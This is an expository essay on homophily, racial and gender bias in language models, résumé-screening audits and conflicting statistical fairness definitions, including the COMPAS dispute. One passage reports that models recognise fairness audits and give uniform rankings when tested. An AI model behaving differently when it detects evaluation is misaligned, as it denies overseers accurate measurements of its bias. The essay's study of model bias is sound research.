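Chun says that Lazarsfeld and Merton asked how similar values help to form or break friendships, rather than assuming homophily, and that later researchers kept the term but dropped the question. The passages that Albrecht and colleagues quote mostly support this. In their essay, Lazarsfeld and Merton call it misleading to ask whether birds of a feather flock together, and in a footnote they describe homophily and heterophily as "descriptive, not interpretative" concepts. Kurgan and colleagues quote an unpublished draft from 1949 that describes homophily as "not a fixed tendency" but a result of social and cultural forces. Chun co-wrote both archival studies, so they aren't independent checks, but these quotations are hard to read any other way.

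Chun's claim that the change came entirely after 1954 is less convincing. In his half of the essay, Lazarsfeld had already moved from one housing project to a general model of friendship, with much conjecture in between.

Chun also objects that the essay ignored Black residents' answers, and says this was because all of them counted as liberal. Kurgan and colleagues put the share at 88%. The essay's stated reason was that too few illiberal or ambivalent Black residents had friends in the project to allow a comparison, but the researchers did not apply this standard consistently. Albrecht and colleagues found 28 friendships in which a Black liberal named an ambivalent resident and 22 in which an ambivalent resident named a Black liberal, both more than the 12 that supported the claim about white illiberals. They also found no table in the archive that grouped Black and white residents together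 by their views. The evidence for friendship based on shared values therefore came only from white people, and the researchers never tested whether shared values could bring Black and white residents together.

Chun's best evidence about later users of the concept is a widely cited 2001 review by McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook. It lists geography, family, organisations, social roles, ways of thinking and the ending of ties as causes of homophily, but doesn't list racism or discrimination. Geography could include segregated housing, but the word doesn't indicate that anyone arranged the segregation. Chun concludes that the concept turns hate into love, because people can show a preference for their own kind by moving away when others arrive. This criticism applies to models that explain segregation by comfort, but not to the definition that McPherson and colleagues now give, which leaves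 the cause open.

It is also doubtful that homophily explains what social networks do, although Kurgan and colleagues trace online echo chambers to it. A programmer who had never heard of homophily could write a rule that counts shared friends, and that rule would separate the groups in the example above just as well.

### Choice, opportunity and imposed segregation

Hilltown's real name was Addison Terrace. Its Black and white families lived in separate buildings, except in one building, where they lived on separate floors. This matters because women, who accounted for 75% of the friendships the researchers analysed, met most of their friends as neighbours.

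Suppose half the project's residents are of each race, but each building houses only one race. A resident who doesn't care about race finds 80% of their friends in their own building and the rest anywhere in the project. The share of same-race friends will be 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. This looks like a strong preference when compared with the project as a whole, but it matches the mix of people the resident was likely to meet. "Birds of a Feather", the 2001 review, calls the similarity that comes from the available pool "baseline homophily" and anything beyond it "inbreeding homophily". The split between the two depends on whom the researcher counts as part of the pool.

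Limited opportunity can arise by accident, as when people work the same shift, or someone can impose it. Addison Terrace had both a racial housing plan and an income limit. White families who earned too much moved out and bought homes, while discrimination in jobs and mortgages kept Black families in the project longer. A record of friendships and addresses would look much the same whether people had chosen their neighbours or a housing authority had chosen for them.

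Thomas Schelling showed in 1971 that individual choices alone can produce strong segregation, even if everyone would accept being in the minority. In his model, people of two colours move whenever too few of their neighbours share their colour. Chun objects that Schelling deliberately left out organised discrimination and economic differences, and that his model starts from random positions, which no American city ever did. Schelling's result still holds, but the model can't show that preferences caused segregation in a real city.

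Better data can separate some of these causes. Andreas Wimmer and Kevin Lewis studied the Facebook pages of 1,640 students in one college year and found that much apparent racial homophily had other sources. Some of it reflected narrower ethnic ties, such as those among Chinese or South Asian students, and some came from class, region, shared tastes or the way Facebook encourages people to return a friendship.

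Random assignment would give stronger evidence about opportunity. If a college allocated rooms by lottery and students befriended neighbours of any race equally often, racial separation in colleges without a lottery would probably come from who lived near whom. Unlike the Hilltown survey, repeated interviews could show whether friends were alike before they met or became alike later.

A social network has even better data, because it can record which suggestions it showed and which ones users accepted. If users accept people from both groups equally often but 95% of suggestions come from their own group, the rule is causing the separation. To find out what users prefer, the company could show some of them random suggestions. It should also record who refused whom, because if one group turns down the other's invitations, both will end up with friends mostly like themselves even though only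 the group that refused chose this.

None of these methods alone would identify imposed segregation, because a lottery or an experiment shows what people do once the restriction is gone. To identify it, researchers need leases, mortgage rules and housing plans like the one at Addison Terrace.

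## Language models and distinctions nobody specified

A friend recommender that counts shared contacts can separate two groups without any record of who belongs to which. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can do something similar with words. In the first and longest stage of training, a language model processes a huge amount of text and learns to predict each word from the words before it. The label for each example is the word that came next, so nobody needs to sort people into groups.

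The model represents each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar lists. "Nurse" and "doctor" both appear near "hospital" and "patient", so their lists become alike, but if "nurse" appears near "she" more often than "doctor" does, the lists will also differ to reflect that. The lists for first names likewise reflect the places, jobs and crimes in the stories where those names appear, and the lists for spellings and phrases reflect which groups use them more. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people may acquire implicit biases in much the same way, from regularities in their surroundings.

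### Measuring associations between words

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues published the word-embedding association test, which they adapted from a psychological test that times how quickly people pair concepts. Their test takes two sets of target words and two sets of attribute words. *Effect of dimensionality change on the bias of word embeddings* (2023) gives the example of flowers and insects as targets, with pleasant and unpleasant words as attributes.

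The test measures the similarity of two words by the cosine of the angle between their lists of numbers, which is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The score of a target word *w* is

*s*(*w*) = (average cosine with the pleasant words) − (average cosine with the unpleasant words).

Suppose "rose" scores 0.3, "tulip" 0.2, "moth" −0.1 and "wasp" −0.2. The flowers average 0.25 and the insects −0.15, a gap of 0.40. Dividing by the standard deviation of all four scores, about 0.21, gives an effect size of 1.9, close to the maximum of 2. The test then regroups the target words in every possible way and counts how often the gap is at least as large, to see whether chance could explain it. Four words can form two labelled pairs in six ways, and only the original grouping has a gap this large, so chance would produce this result one time in six. With eight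 words in each set there are 12,870 groupings, which makes the test much more informative.

When researchers replaced the flowers and insects with names, European-American names were closer to pleasant words than African American names were, and this result made the test famous. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) later found the same with a larger vocabulary of emotional words, but found no clear difference of this kind between men's and women's names. Other associations did differ by gender. According to *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022), words such as "brother" and "grandfather" were closer to science words than their female counterparts were. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) cites an earlier example in which embeddings completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker".

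Some of these associations describe the world accurately. Using embeddings trained on 840 billion words and US labour statistics, Caliskan and colleagues also found that female names were closer to occupations that employed more women. No statistic could justify the result about pleasant names in this way. *Can We Derive Explicit and Implicit Bias from Corpus?* (2019) objects that the test mixes opinions that writers state openly with ones they only imply. The test also suits older embeddings, which give a word the same numbers in every sentence. Current models recompute these numbers for each context, so researchers now mostly study the judgements a model produces.

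### The same message in two dialects

African American English is a dialect with its own consistent grammar. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), published in *Nature* later that year, tested whether the dialect alone would change what language models predicted about a speaker. The study used 2,019 tweets in African American English with translations into Standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its translation begins "I am so happy". The study also used tweets in the two dialects whose meanings did not match, because dialect and subject matter tend to go together in real life.

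Without mentioning race, the researchers put each text into a sentence such as "A person who says this tends to be" and compared the probabilities that a model gave to possible next words. Across 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the words linked to African American English were strongly negative. GPT-4's top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". But when the researchers asked openly about African Americans, its top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". The covert associations most resembled the stereotypes that Americans had reported in a 1933 survey.

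The models also linked African American English most strongly to jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and least to ones such as professor, economist and psychologist. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, they favoured conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standard American English. For defendants who had committed first-degree murder, they favoured a death sentence in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standard American English. These figures can't predict what would happen in a real court, which would have other evidence, but they show that dialect influences the output when there is little else to go on. Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether a general bias against dialects or non-standard grammar could explain the results, and concluded that it could not adequately do so.

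After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further. In one common method, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3, which had no such training, with GPT-3.5, which did. The favourability of the words that the models openly associated with African Americans rose from −0.2 to 1.0, on a scale from −2 to 2. For words associated with the dialect, it rose only from −1.1 to −1.0, a difference that could be due to chance. The two models also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the rest of the study.

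### Dialect in newer models

The main finding has held up. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations in early 2026, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Törnberg wrote 15 short self-introductions in both dialects and asked the models yes-or-no questions about them. All 19 models were less likely to call the writer hireable when the text was in African American English. The gap averaged 30 percentage points and was statistically significant for 14 models. Sixteen models also rated these writers as less intelligent, and that gap averaged 18 points across all 19.

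The largest gap, 77 points, was on whether the text sounded professional. This answer could be unfair even if it accurately reports what American employers consider professional, just as the rule about North and South graduates was unfair because the manager reviews it accurately predicted were unfair. Accuracy is also a much less plausible defence of the answers about intelligence, since the two versions of each text said the same thing.

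Names had a different effect in the same models. When Törnberg changed only the first name in 211 short biographies, all 19 models rated people with Black names as slightly more hireable than people with white names, by 3 points on average. For Arab names the advantage was 8 points. Yet 18 of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined. Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that is easiest to check, name-based bias in hiring decisions, and have not corrected other biases. This is plausible, but he did not test the models before and after such a correction.

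In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues asked three models to rate the same 2,019 pairs of tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as politeness and laziness. The models rated the African American English version worse on most traits, and the gaps generally grew when both versions appeared in one prompt. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. This matters for hiring because programs often compare applicants.

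Naming the dialect in such a comparison widened the gaps further in two of the models. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann's results, but a model can praise a group in general and still mark down a member's writing. Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans without showing any text, whereas Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of a text that the model was judging.

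Kondapally and colleagues also trained one model to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. The training narrowed the gap for about half of the traits and widened it for others. It worked less reliably when the model had to compare the two versions directly.

### Screening résumés

Economists have long tested employers by sending out identical applications under different names. In the largest recent American experiment, with about 83,000 applications, those with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to get a reply. Researchers have now run many similar tests on language models.

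Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of applications for real entry-level jobs. The applications in each pair were identical except for a Black or white name. The model had to answer "yes" or "no" to whether each applicant should get a telephone interview. A further comparison varied gender. Five of the models show the range of results, in percentage points:

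| Model | Advantage of white names | Advantage of male names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male names. The last model in the table had no significant gap in either column. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, although they had only one model from 2023 to represent the older generation.

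Other audits also find preferences for women and minority candidates. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) covered six models and three tasks, and all 22 gender biases it found favoured women. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested 29 models on candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained further after pretraining chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, but disabled candidates 6% less often than others. Being a woman helped a candidate about as much as an extra year of education.

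Age can count against applicants too. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten models choose between two applicants. Names signaled race and gender, and graduation dates signaled age. All ten models chose applicants over 45 less often than applicants under 35, by between 1.2 and 12.7 percentage points.

Some audits find a preference for women, but others find one for men. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) tested five mostly older models by asking them to estimate salaries from male and female versions of 2,484 résumés. Every model gave the men higher estimates on average, by 1.0 to 2.8%, in the role of either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. The versions also differed in wording, with words like "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. When both versions used the same wording, male names, titles and pronouns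 still raised the estimates in three of four models in the ordinary recruiter role, but in only one of four in the expert role.

The strongest evidence for no effect comes from Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and compared ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, Black names scored 0.047 points higher than white ones on a scale from 1 to 5, which was not significant after the correction. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) also found no overall effect of names, although some combinations of model and job showed differences.

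### Why the audits disagree

One reason is that studies convey a person's identity to the model in different ways. Wang and colleagues stated each candidate's race, sex and disability outright, while most other researchers used names. A name is a weaker signal and carries other information, including social class. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentFairBench*, found that the social class models inferred from the names in their audit closely followed race. A gap found using names may therefore partly reflect class.

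The form of the answer also affects which distinctions appear. A yes-or-no decision hides small differences that a score would reveal. *Can AI Judge You?* found differences in the importance of required qualifications in 39 of 56 combinations of job and model when it used scores, but in only 15 when it used yes-or-no decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran cite an earlier study in which the same models favoured some groups when choosing whom to hire but gave them lower salaries. When a model ranks several people, their order on the page can also affect the ranking. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings of four, first-listed candidates gained about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any group gained from its names.

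Models can also detect an audit. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equal every time. When asked afterwards what the request had been for, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias in 89% of cases. But they also ranked applications equal when only a hobby differed, so the ties alone aren't evidence of a hidden preference. The researchers had to vary the applicants' qualifications too to get a usable result.

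Some apparent effects are statistical mistakes. An auditor may compare the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six groups with the difference between two runs of the same prompt. Morla and colleagues show that the six-group gap is larger on average even if names have no effect, because six random scores spread out more than two do. With bell-shaped noise of standard deviation *σ*, the expected spread is 2.53*σ* for six scores and 1.13*σ* for two, a ratio of 2.25. In an early draft, they had treated a ratio of 2.4 as substantial bias. After they corrected this, some hiring tests still showed a small effect, with white men scoring lowest.

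Averages can hide problems in individual cases. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) compared the summaries that models wrote of the same résumé under different names. For most of the models, extreme differences were less common when the résumé was long or the candidate fitted the job well. Applicants with short or unusual records may therefore face more arbitrary treatment than an average suggests.

### From test prompts to real hiring

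All of these researchers wrote their own prompts, whereas an employer's software has its own instructions, cut-offs and human users. Adding even a few realistic details can change the result. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, added company names, descriptions of company culture and instructions such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates. Telling the models to avoid bias, which had worked in simpler tests, no longer solved the problem. The researchers then found the directions in the models' internal numbers that represented race and gender and neutralised them, which kept the gaps below 2.5 points.

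Selectivity alone can magnify the effect of a small bias. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models gave Black names a rating advantage of about 0.04 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would make the favoured group about 3% more likely to pass a cut-off that half of applicants pass, but about 11% more likely to pass one that only 1% pass. A difference that looks harmless in a test could therefore matter when an employer accepts few of its applicants. The advantage could also disappear, since it shrank when Vohra and Ravikiran let the models reason before answering.

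The dialect results show much larger gaps, but they are harder to apply to hiring because people usually write résumés in formal English. Dialect seems more likely to affect a screening program that reads chat messages, interview transcripts or social media posts. Removing names from résumés would not completely hide identity. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a test of nine models in which the remaining text of anonymised résumés still revealed demographic information.

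When many employers use similar models, the same people may be rejected everywhere. Bone and colleagues found that at least nine of their ten models preferred an applicant's competitor 17.3% of the time, compared with about 1% if each model had chosen independently at random. This happened more often to older applicants (20.1%) than to younger ones (14.5%). Much of this agreement probably reflects real differences in qualifications, but an older applicant rejected because of age at one firm would have less chance of finding another that decides differently.

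A better test would be to run an employer's actual software on past applications with the names or wording changed, and check whether different applicants got through. Researchers would also need to know whom the recruiters then interviewed. Audits of language models on their own are most useful for deciding what to look for.

### What later training changes

Critics who say that algorithms inherit injustice usually mean that models copy the past, which describes the dialect results well. People have long judged speakers of African American English unfavorably, the text that models learn from contains those attitudes, and later training has apparently done little to remove them.

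The idea that models copy human employers doesn't fit the preferences for women and Black candidates nearly as well. Employers reply to Black applicants less often, so a model that favours them has not simply copied employers. Wang and colleagues compared ten models before and after further training. Their figures imply that the advantage for women rose from about 3% to 13% and the advantage for Black candidates from about 2% to 10%, while the penalty for disabled candidates grew from about 3% to 8%. But the models also hardly responded to qualifications before this training, and the weight they gave them rose roughly three- to fivefold. Part of the change may therefore be that the models began to use all the information about a candidate.

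Bone and colleagues made a similar comparison using names and found much smaller changes for race and gender. Later training raised the chances of Black and female applicants by 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points on average, and a few unusual models accounted for much of this. Two of those models, Gemma 3 and Granite 4, started with an inherited bias, choosing Black applicants 7.1 and 6.5 points less often than white applicants. After later training, Gemma 3 chose Black applicants 0.2 points less often than white applicants, and Granite 4 chose them 1.0 point more often.

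Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed one model, OLMo 3, through each stage of training. They asked it for stories about workers in 15 occupations without specifying gender. Before chat training, the model already made more workers female than US labour statistics would suggest in nearly all the occupations they checked. Each later stage increased the odds of a female character, and by the last stage they were 3.14 times as high as at the start. If that multiplier applied equally to every occupation, one whose characters were 10% women would rise to 26%, and one at 60% would rise to 82%. The second would still seem more female than the first, so a model could write about more women and keep its occupational stereotypes.

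The cause of this shift is unclear. The examples in the first of the later stages contained only 7.7% more female words than male ones, which Gadhia and colleagues consider too small a difference to explain it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* suggests that developers may have trained models to avoid disadvantaging minorities and overcorrected, but a preference for women can appear without anyone intending it.

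People also write and select the material for later training, so it can introduce new disadvantages or strengthen existing ones. Wang and colleagues found that material supporting equality for disabled people was 34% less common in OLMo 3's safety examples than similar material about gender, and 40% less common than material about race. This might explain why women and Black candidates gained but disabled candidates did not, although the comparison can't prove it.

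The age penalty is the clearest case of a disadvantage that grew late in training. Eight of Bone and colleagues' ten models became less likely to choose older applicants, and Granite 4 went from no gap to a 10-point gap. In the OLMo model, the change came mainly in the stage that most improved its use of qualifications. The model may have learned the penalty from the new examples or begun to reflect an attitude already present in the original training text.

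## Statistical measures of fairness and why they conflict

Most audits of language models compare one figure between groups, such as the average rating or the share of applicants who pass. Requiring that figure to be equal is only one definition of fairness. Psychologists who studied school and job tests had worked out most of the other definitions by 1976 and found that the definitions conflict.

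### Test fairness in the 1960s and 1970s

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 brought the tests used by American employers and colleges under public scrutiny. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the subsequent attempts to define a fair test. T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service gave the first formal definition in 1966. It uses the line that best predicts college grades from test scores for all students together. The test is biased if this line consistently predicts grades that are too high or too low for members of some group, and Cleary thought it might be unfair if the predictions were too low. She checked the SAT, a college admission test, at three state colleges and found little bias of this kind. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted better grades for Black students than they went on to get.

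Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how a college uses a test. He proposed that the number of people selected from each group should be proportional to the number who would succeed. If 30% of one group and 20% of another would succeed, a college that admits 15% of the first should admit 10% of the second. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed that colleges should select the same percentage of the people in each group who would succeed. That year Robert Linn described a definition that requires the same percentage of the people selected from each group to succeed.

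Richard Darlington had already shown in 1971 that such definitions conflict. Let *c* be the correlation between group membership and success, and *v* the correlation between test scores and success. Darlington calculated the correlation between group membership and test scores that each definition requires of a fair test. It is *c*/*v* under Cleary's definition, *c* under Thorndike's, *cv* if group membership can affect scores only through ability, and 0 if the groups must score equally. With *c* = 0.2 and *v* = 0.5, the four values are 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The first three agree only if the test predicts success perfectly (*v* = 1) or the groups succeed equally often (*c* = 0). Computer scientists arrived at the same two exceptions in 2016.

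Research on these definitions almost stopped after 1976. Linn wrote that year that "values are implicit in the models", and Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick wanted to replace the competing definitions with openly weighing benefits and harms. In 2001, Cole called the results of this research disappointing because nobody had found an agreed way to tell whether a test was fair.

### Five definitions in current use

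Write *A* for a person's group, *Y* for the recorded outcome and *D* for the decision, with *D* = 1 if the program selects or flags the person. Demographic parity requires the program to select the same share of each group:

P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 0) = P(*D* = 1 | *A* = 1).

This definition doesn't use outcomes, so it can help when the records are unreliable. The firm that passed every North graduate and no South graduate violates it, and we can see that without the managers' biased reviews. But it would be a bad standard for breast cancer screening, because the disease is far more common in women. Carey and Wu (2022), in *The Fairness Field Guide*, mention that a firm could also satisfy the definition by choosing one group's candidates carefully and the other's at random. Ferrara points out that a model may favour a group on one feature, penalise it on another, and still select equal shares.

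Equal opportunity is Cole's definition under a newer name. It compares only people who have the outcome:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 0) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = 1).

It suits the cancer example because it requires a program to detect the same share of sick people in each group, however common the disease is. It does not protect people who lack the predicted outcome from unequal error rates. A shop's face recognition system could catch 90% of thieves of every race and still wrongly stop 1% of innocent white customers and 10% of innocent Black customers.

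Equalised odds would rule out that system, because it applies the same condition to people without the outcome as well:

P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = 0) = P(*D* = 1 | *Y* = *y*, *A* = 1) for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1.

Equalised odds is unreliable when the labels are biased. A program that passed exactly the North and South graduates with favourable reviews would satisfy it, because the firm's records would show no errors, but the program would reject 20 South graduates who did the job well.

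Calibration concerns a score *R* instead of a decision. For every score *r* and each group *a*, it requires

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *A* = *a*) = *r*.

If a cancer score is calibrated, a score of 10% means a 10% risk in every group, so a doctor has no reason to treat two patients with that score differently because of their group. But a calibrated score can be needlessly crude. Suppose 60% of the applicants in a group would repay a loan. A bank could distinguish most of those who would repay from those who wouldn't by looking at their accounts, but it instead gives everyone in the group a score of 0.6. That score is calibrated, yet if the bank lends only to applicants who score above 0.7, it rejects the whole group.

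Individual fairness, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed in 2012, requires similar scores for similar people:

|*r*(*x*) − *r*(*x*′)| ≤ *d*(*x*, *x*′),

where *d* measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for the task. Robert Guion had defined a special case in 1966, when he called it unfair if people equally likely to succeed in a job were not equally likely to get it. The condition rules out the firm that chooses one group carefully and the other at random. It is little help when people disagree about who is similar. If two students have the same physics mark but only one of them had a physics teacher, whoever writes *d* must decide whether they are equally promising. Guion recognised a related problem, that nobody can observe a person's probability of success.

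### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these definitions became widely known through COMPAS, the risk score that ProPublica examined in 2016. Defendants in Broward County answered a questionnaire when they entered jail, and the software gave each a score from 1 to 10, with scores up to 4 labelled "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the reporters got the scores of 18,610 people from the sheriff's office and kept only those from before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release. They then searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years, leaving out traffic tickets. They could match the records only by name and birth date, and a check of 400 cases found errors in 3.75%.

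ProPublica counted medium and high scores together as "higher risk". The results for Black and white defendants with two full years of records were:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low score, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Higher score, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Low score, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Higher score, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate of new arrests | 51% | 39% |
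| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The reporters emphasised the false positive and false negative rates. Among defendants who were not arrested again, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher score. Among those who were arrested again, white defendants were much more likely than Black defendants to have received a low score.

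Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, pointed to the last row. A higher score was followed by a new arrest about equally often in both groups, a property called predictive parity, which is Linn's 1973 definition. Northpointe later became part of a firm called equivant, whose *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion that the scores were racially biased. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp agreed in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, although they said they were not advocating COMPAS. They found that 29% of white and 35% of Black defendants with low scores had a new arrest, compared with 53% and 56% for medium scores and 73% and 75% for high scores.

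Both sides calculated correctly. They counted the same 805 Black defendants as mistakes but divided by different totals. ProPublica divided by the 1,795 Black defendants with no new arrest, which gives 45%. The company divided by the 2,174 with a higher score, which gives 37%, compared with 41% for white defendants on the same measure. ProPublica confused the two measures in its reply to the company, describing the 45% as a share of "higher risk defendants". The same reply quotes the statistician Andrew Gelman, who said that such a system might be unbiased from the sentencer's point of view but biased from a defendant's. A judge sees the score and wants to know how likely a new arrest is, while a defendant who will not be arrested again wants to know the chance of getting a higher score anyway.

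ProPublica also replied that COMPAS gave higher scores to 59% of Black defendants, though only 51% were arrested again, and to 35% of white defendants, though 39% were. Thorndike's 1971 comparison divides the first share by the second, which gives 1.14 for Black defendants and 0.88 for white defendants. These ratios do not prove that the scores were inaccurate. If everyone in a group had a 55% risk, an accurate score with a cut-off at 50% would flag all of them, although only about 55% would be arrested again.

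Flores and colleagues objected to combining medium and high scores. That choice affects the size of the gap but does not create it. When ProPublica counted only high scores, it found that Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be wrongly rated high risk. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset contained too many re-offenders and that the overall rate of new arrests should have been 36.2%, not 45.1%. This error distorts predictive values, which the company used, but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates that ProPublica used, because each of those rates covers only people with the same outcome.

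### Why the error rates had to differ

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures could not both come out equal in Broward County. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. Of the *pN* people with the outcome, the classifier flags the share 1 − FNR, where FNR is the false negative rate. The number of true positives is therefore

TP = *pN*(1 − FNR).

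The positive predictive value, PPV, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, so there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true one. Multiplying TP by this ratio gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people without the outcome gives the false positive rate:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The first factor is the number of people with the outcome for each person without it. The second is the number of false alarms for each correct alarm, and the third is the share of people with the outcome whom the classifier catches. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates differ too.

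For example, take two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.4 in both:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the outcome | 500 | 300 |
| True positives (60% of them) | 300 | 180 |
| False positives (two for every three true ones) | 200 | 120 |
| People without the outcome | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The classifier flags the same share of people with the outcome in both groups, and flagged people are equally likely to have the outcome in either group. However, people without the outcome are more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

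One can equalise the false positive rates, but the groups will then differ on another measure. Lowering the first group's rate to 17% with the same PPV would mean missing 74% of its members who have the outcome, instead of 40%. Raising the second group's rate to 40% with the same FNR would mean flagging 280 of its members wrongly and 180 correctly, so only 39% of the flags in that group would be correct, compared with 60% in the other.

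In Broward County, the difference in base rates accounts for most of the gap in false positive rates. The actual rates were 45% for Black defendants and 23% for white defendants. Combining the PPV and FNR of Black defendants with the base rate of white defendants, the formula gives a rate of 27%. The rest of the gap comes from differences in PPV and FNR, which could have been changed.

Chouldechova also worked out how the gap in false positive rates could affect punishment. Suppose a low score leads to the minimum sentence and a higher score to the maximum. Among people who will not re-offend, the average difference in sentence between the groups is the gap in false positive rates multiplied by the difference between the maximum and minimum sentences. If the maximum is a year longer than the minimum, the COMPAS figures give 0.214 × 12, or about 2.6 extra months for Black defendants. Differences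 in criminal records explain only part of the gap in false positive rates. Among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, charge and number of earlier offences.

### The same conflict for scores

The formula applies to yes-or-no classifiers. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people with the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people without it. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates.

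A short argument shows why. Let *s*₁ be the average score of people with the outcome and *s*₀ the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, so

*p* *s*₁ + (1 − *p*) *s*₀ = *p*, and therefore (1 − *p*) *s*₀ = *p*(1 − *s*₁).

If *s*₁ is less than 1, dividing gives *s*₀/(1 − *s*₁) = *p*/(1 − *p*). If both groups have the same average scores, the left side is the same for both, so *p* must be too. The only other possibility is *s*₁ = 1 and *s*₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction.

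Kleinberg and colleagues showed that even meeting the three conditions approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem also applies to human judges. When base rates are equal, giving everyone the base rate as their score would meet all three conditions, but the score would not distinguish one person from another.

### An identity for the size of the gaps

The theorem shows that some unfairness has to remain but not how much. Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, derive an equation for the amount. It assumes that the score is calibrated for the whole population, though not necessarily within each group. With *A* = 1 for one group and 0 for the other, they show that

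*B* + *C* = MSE × [P(*A* = 1 | *Y* = 1) − P(*A* = 1 | *Y* = 0)].

*B* adds up the differences in average score between members of the two groups with the same outcome. *C* adds up the differences in outcome between members with the same score. Both sums give more weight to scores and outcomes that are common and include many people from each group. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of (*Y* − *R*)². The bracket measures how unevenly the groups are spread between the two outcomes. It depends only on the population, so a more accurate model has a smaller total.

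In the example with two groups of 1,000, the mean squared error is 0.213 and the bracketed term is 0.208, which multiply to give a total of 0.044. A quarter of this comes from the unequal false positive rates. The rest comes from the people the classifier did not flag, of whom 40% have the outcome in the first group and 17% in the second. Among flagged people, the rate is the same in both groups.

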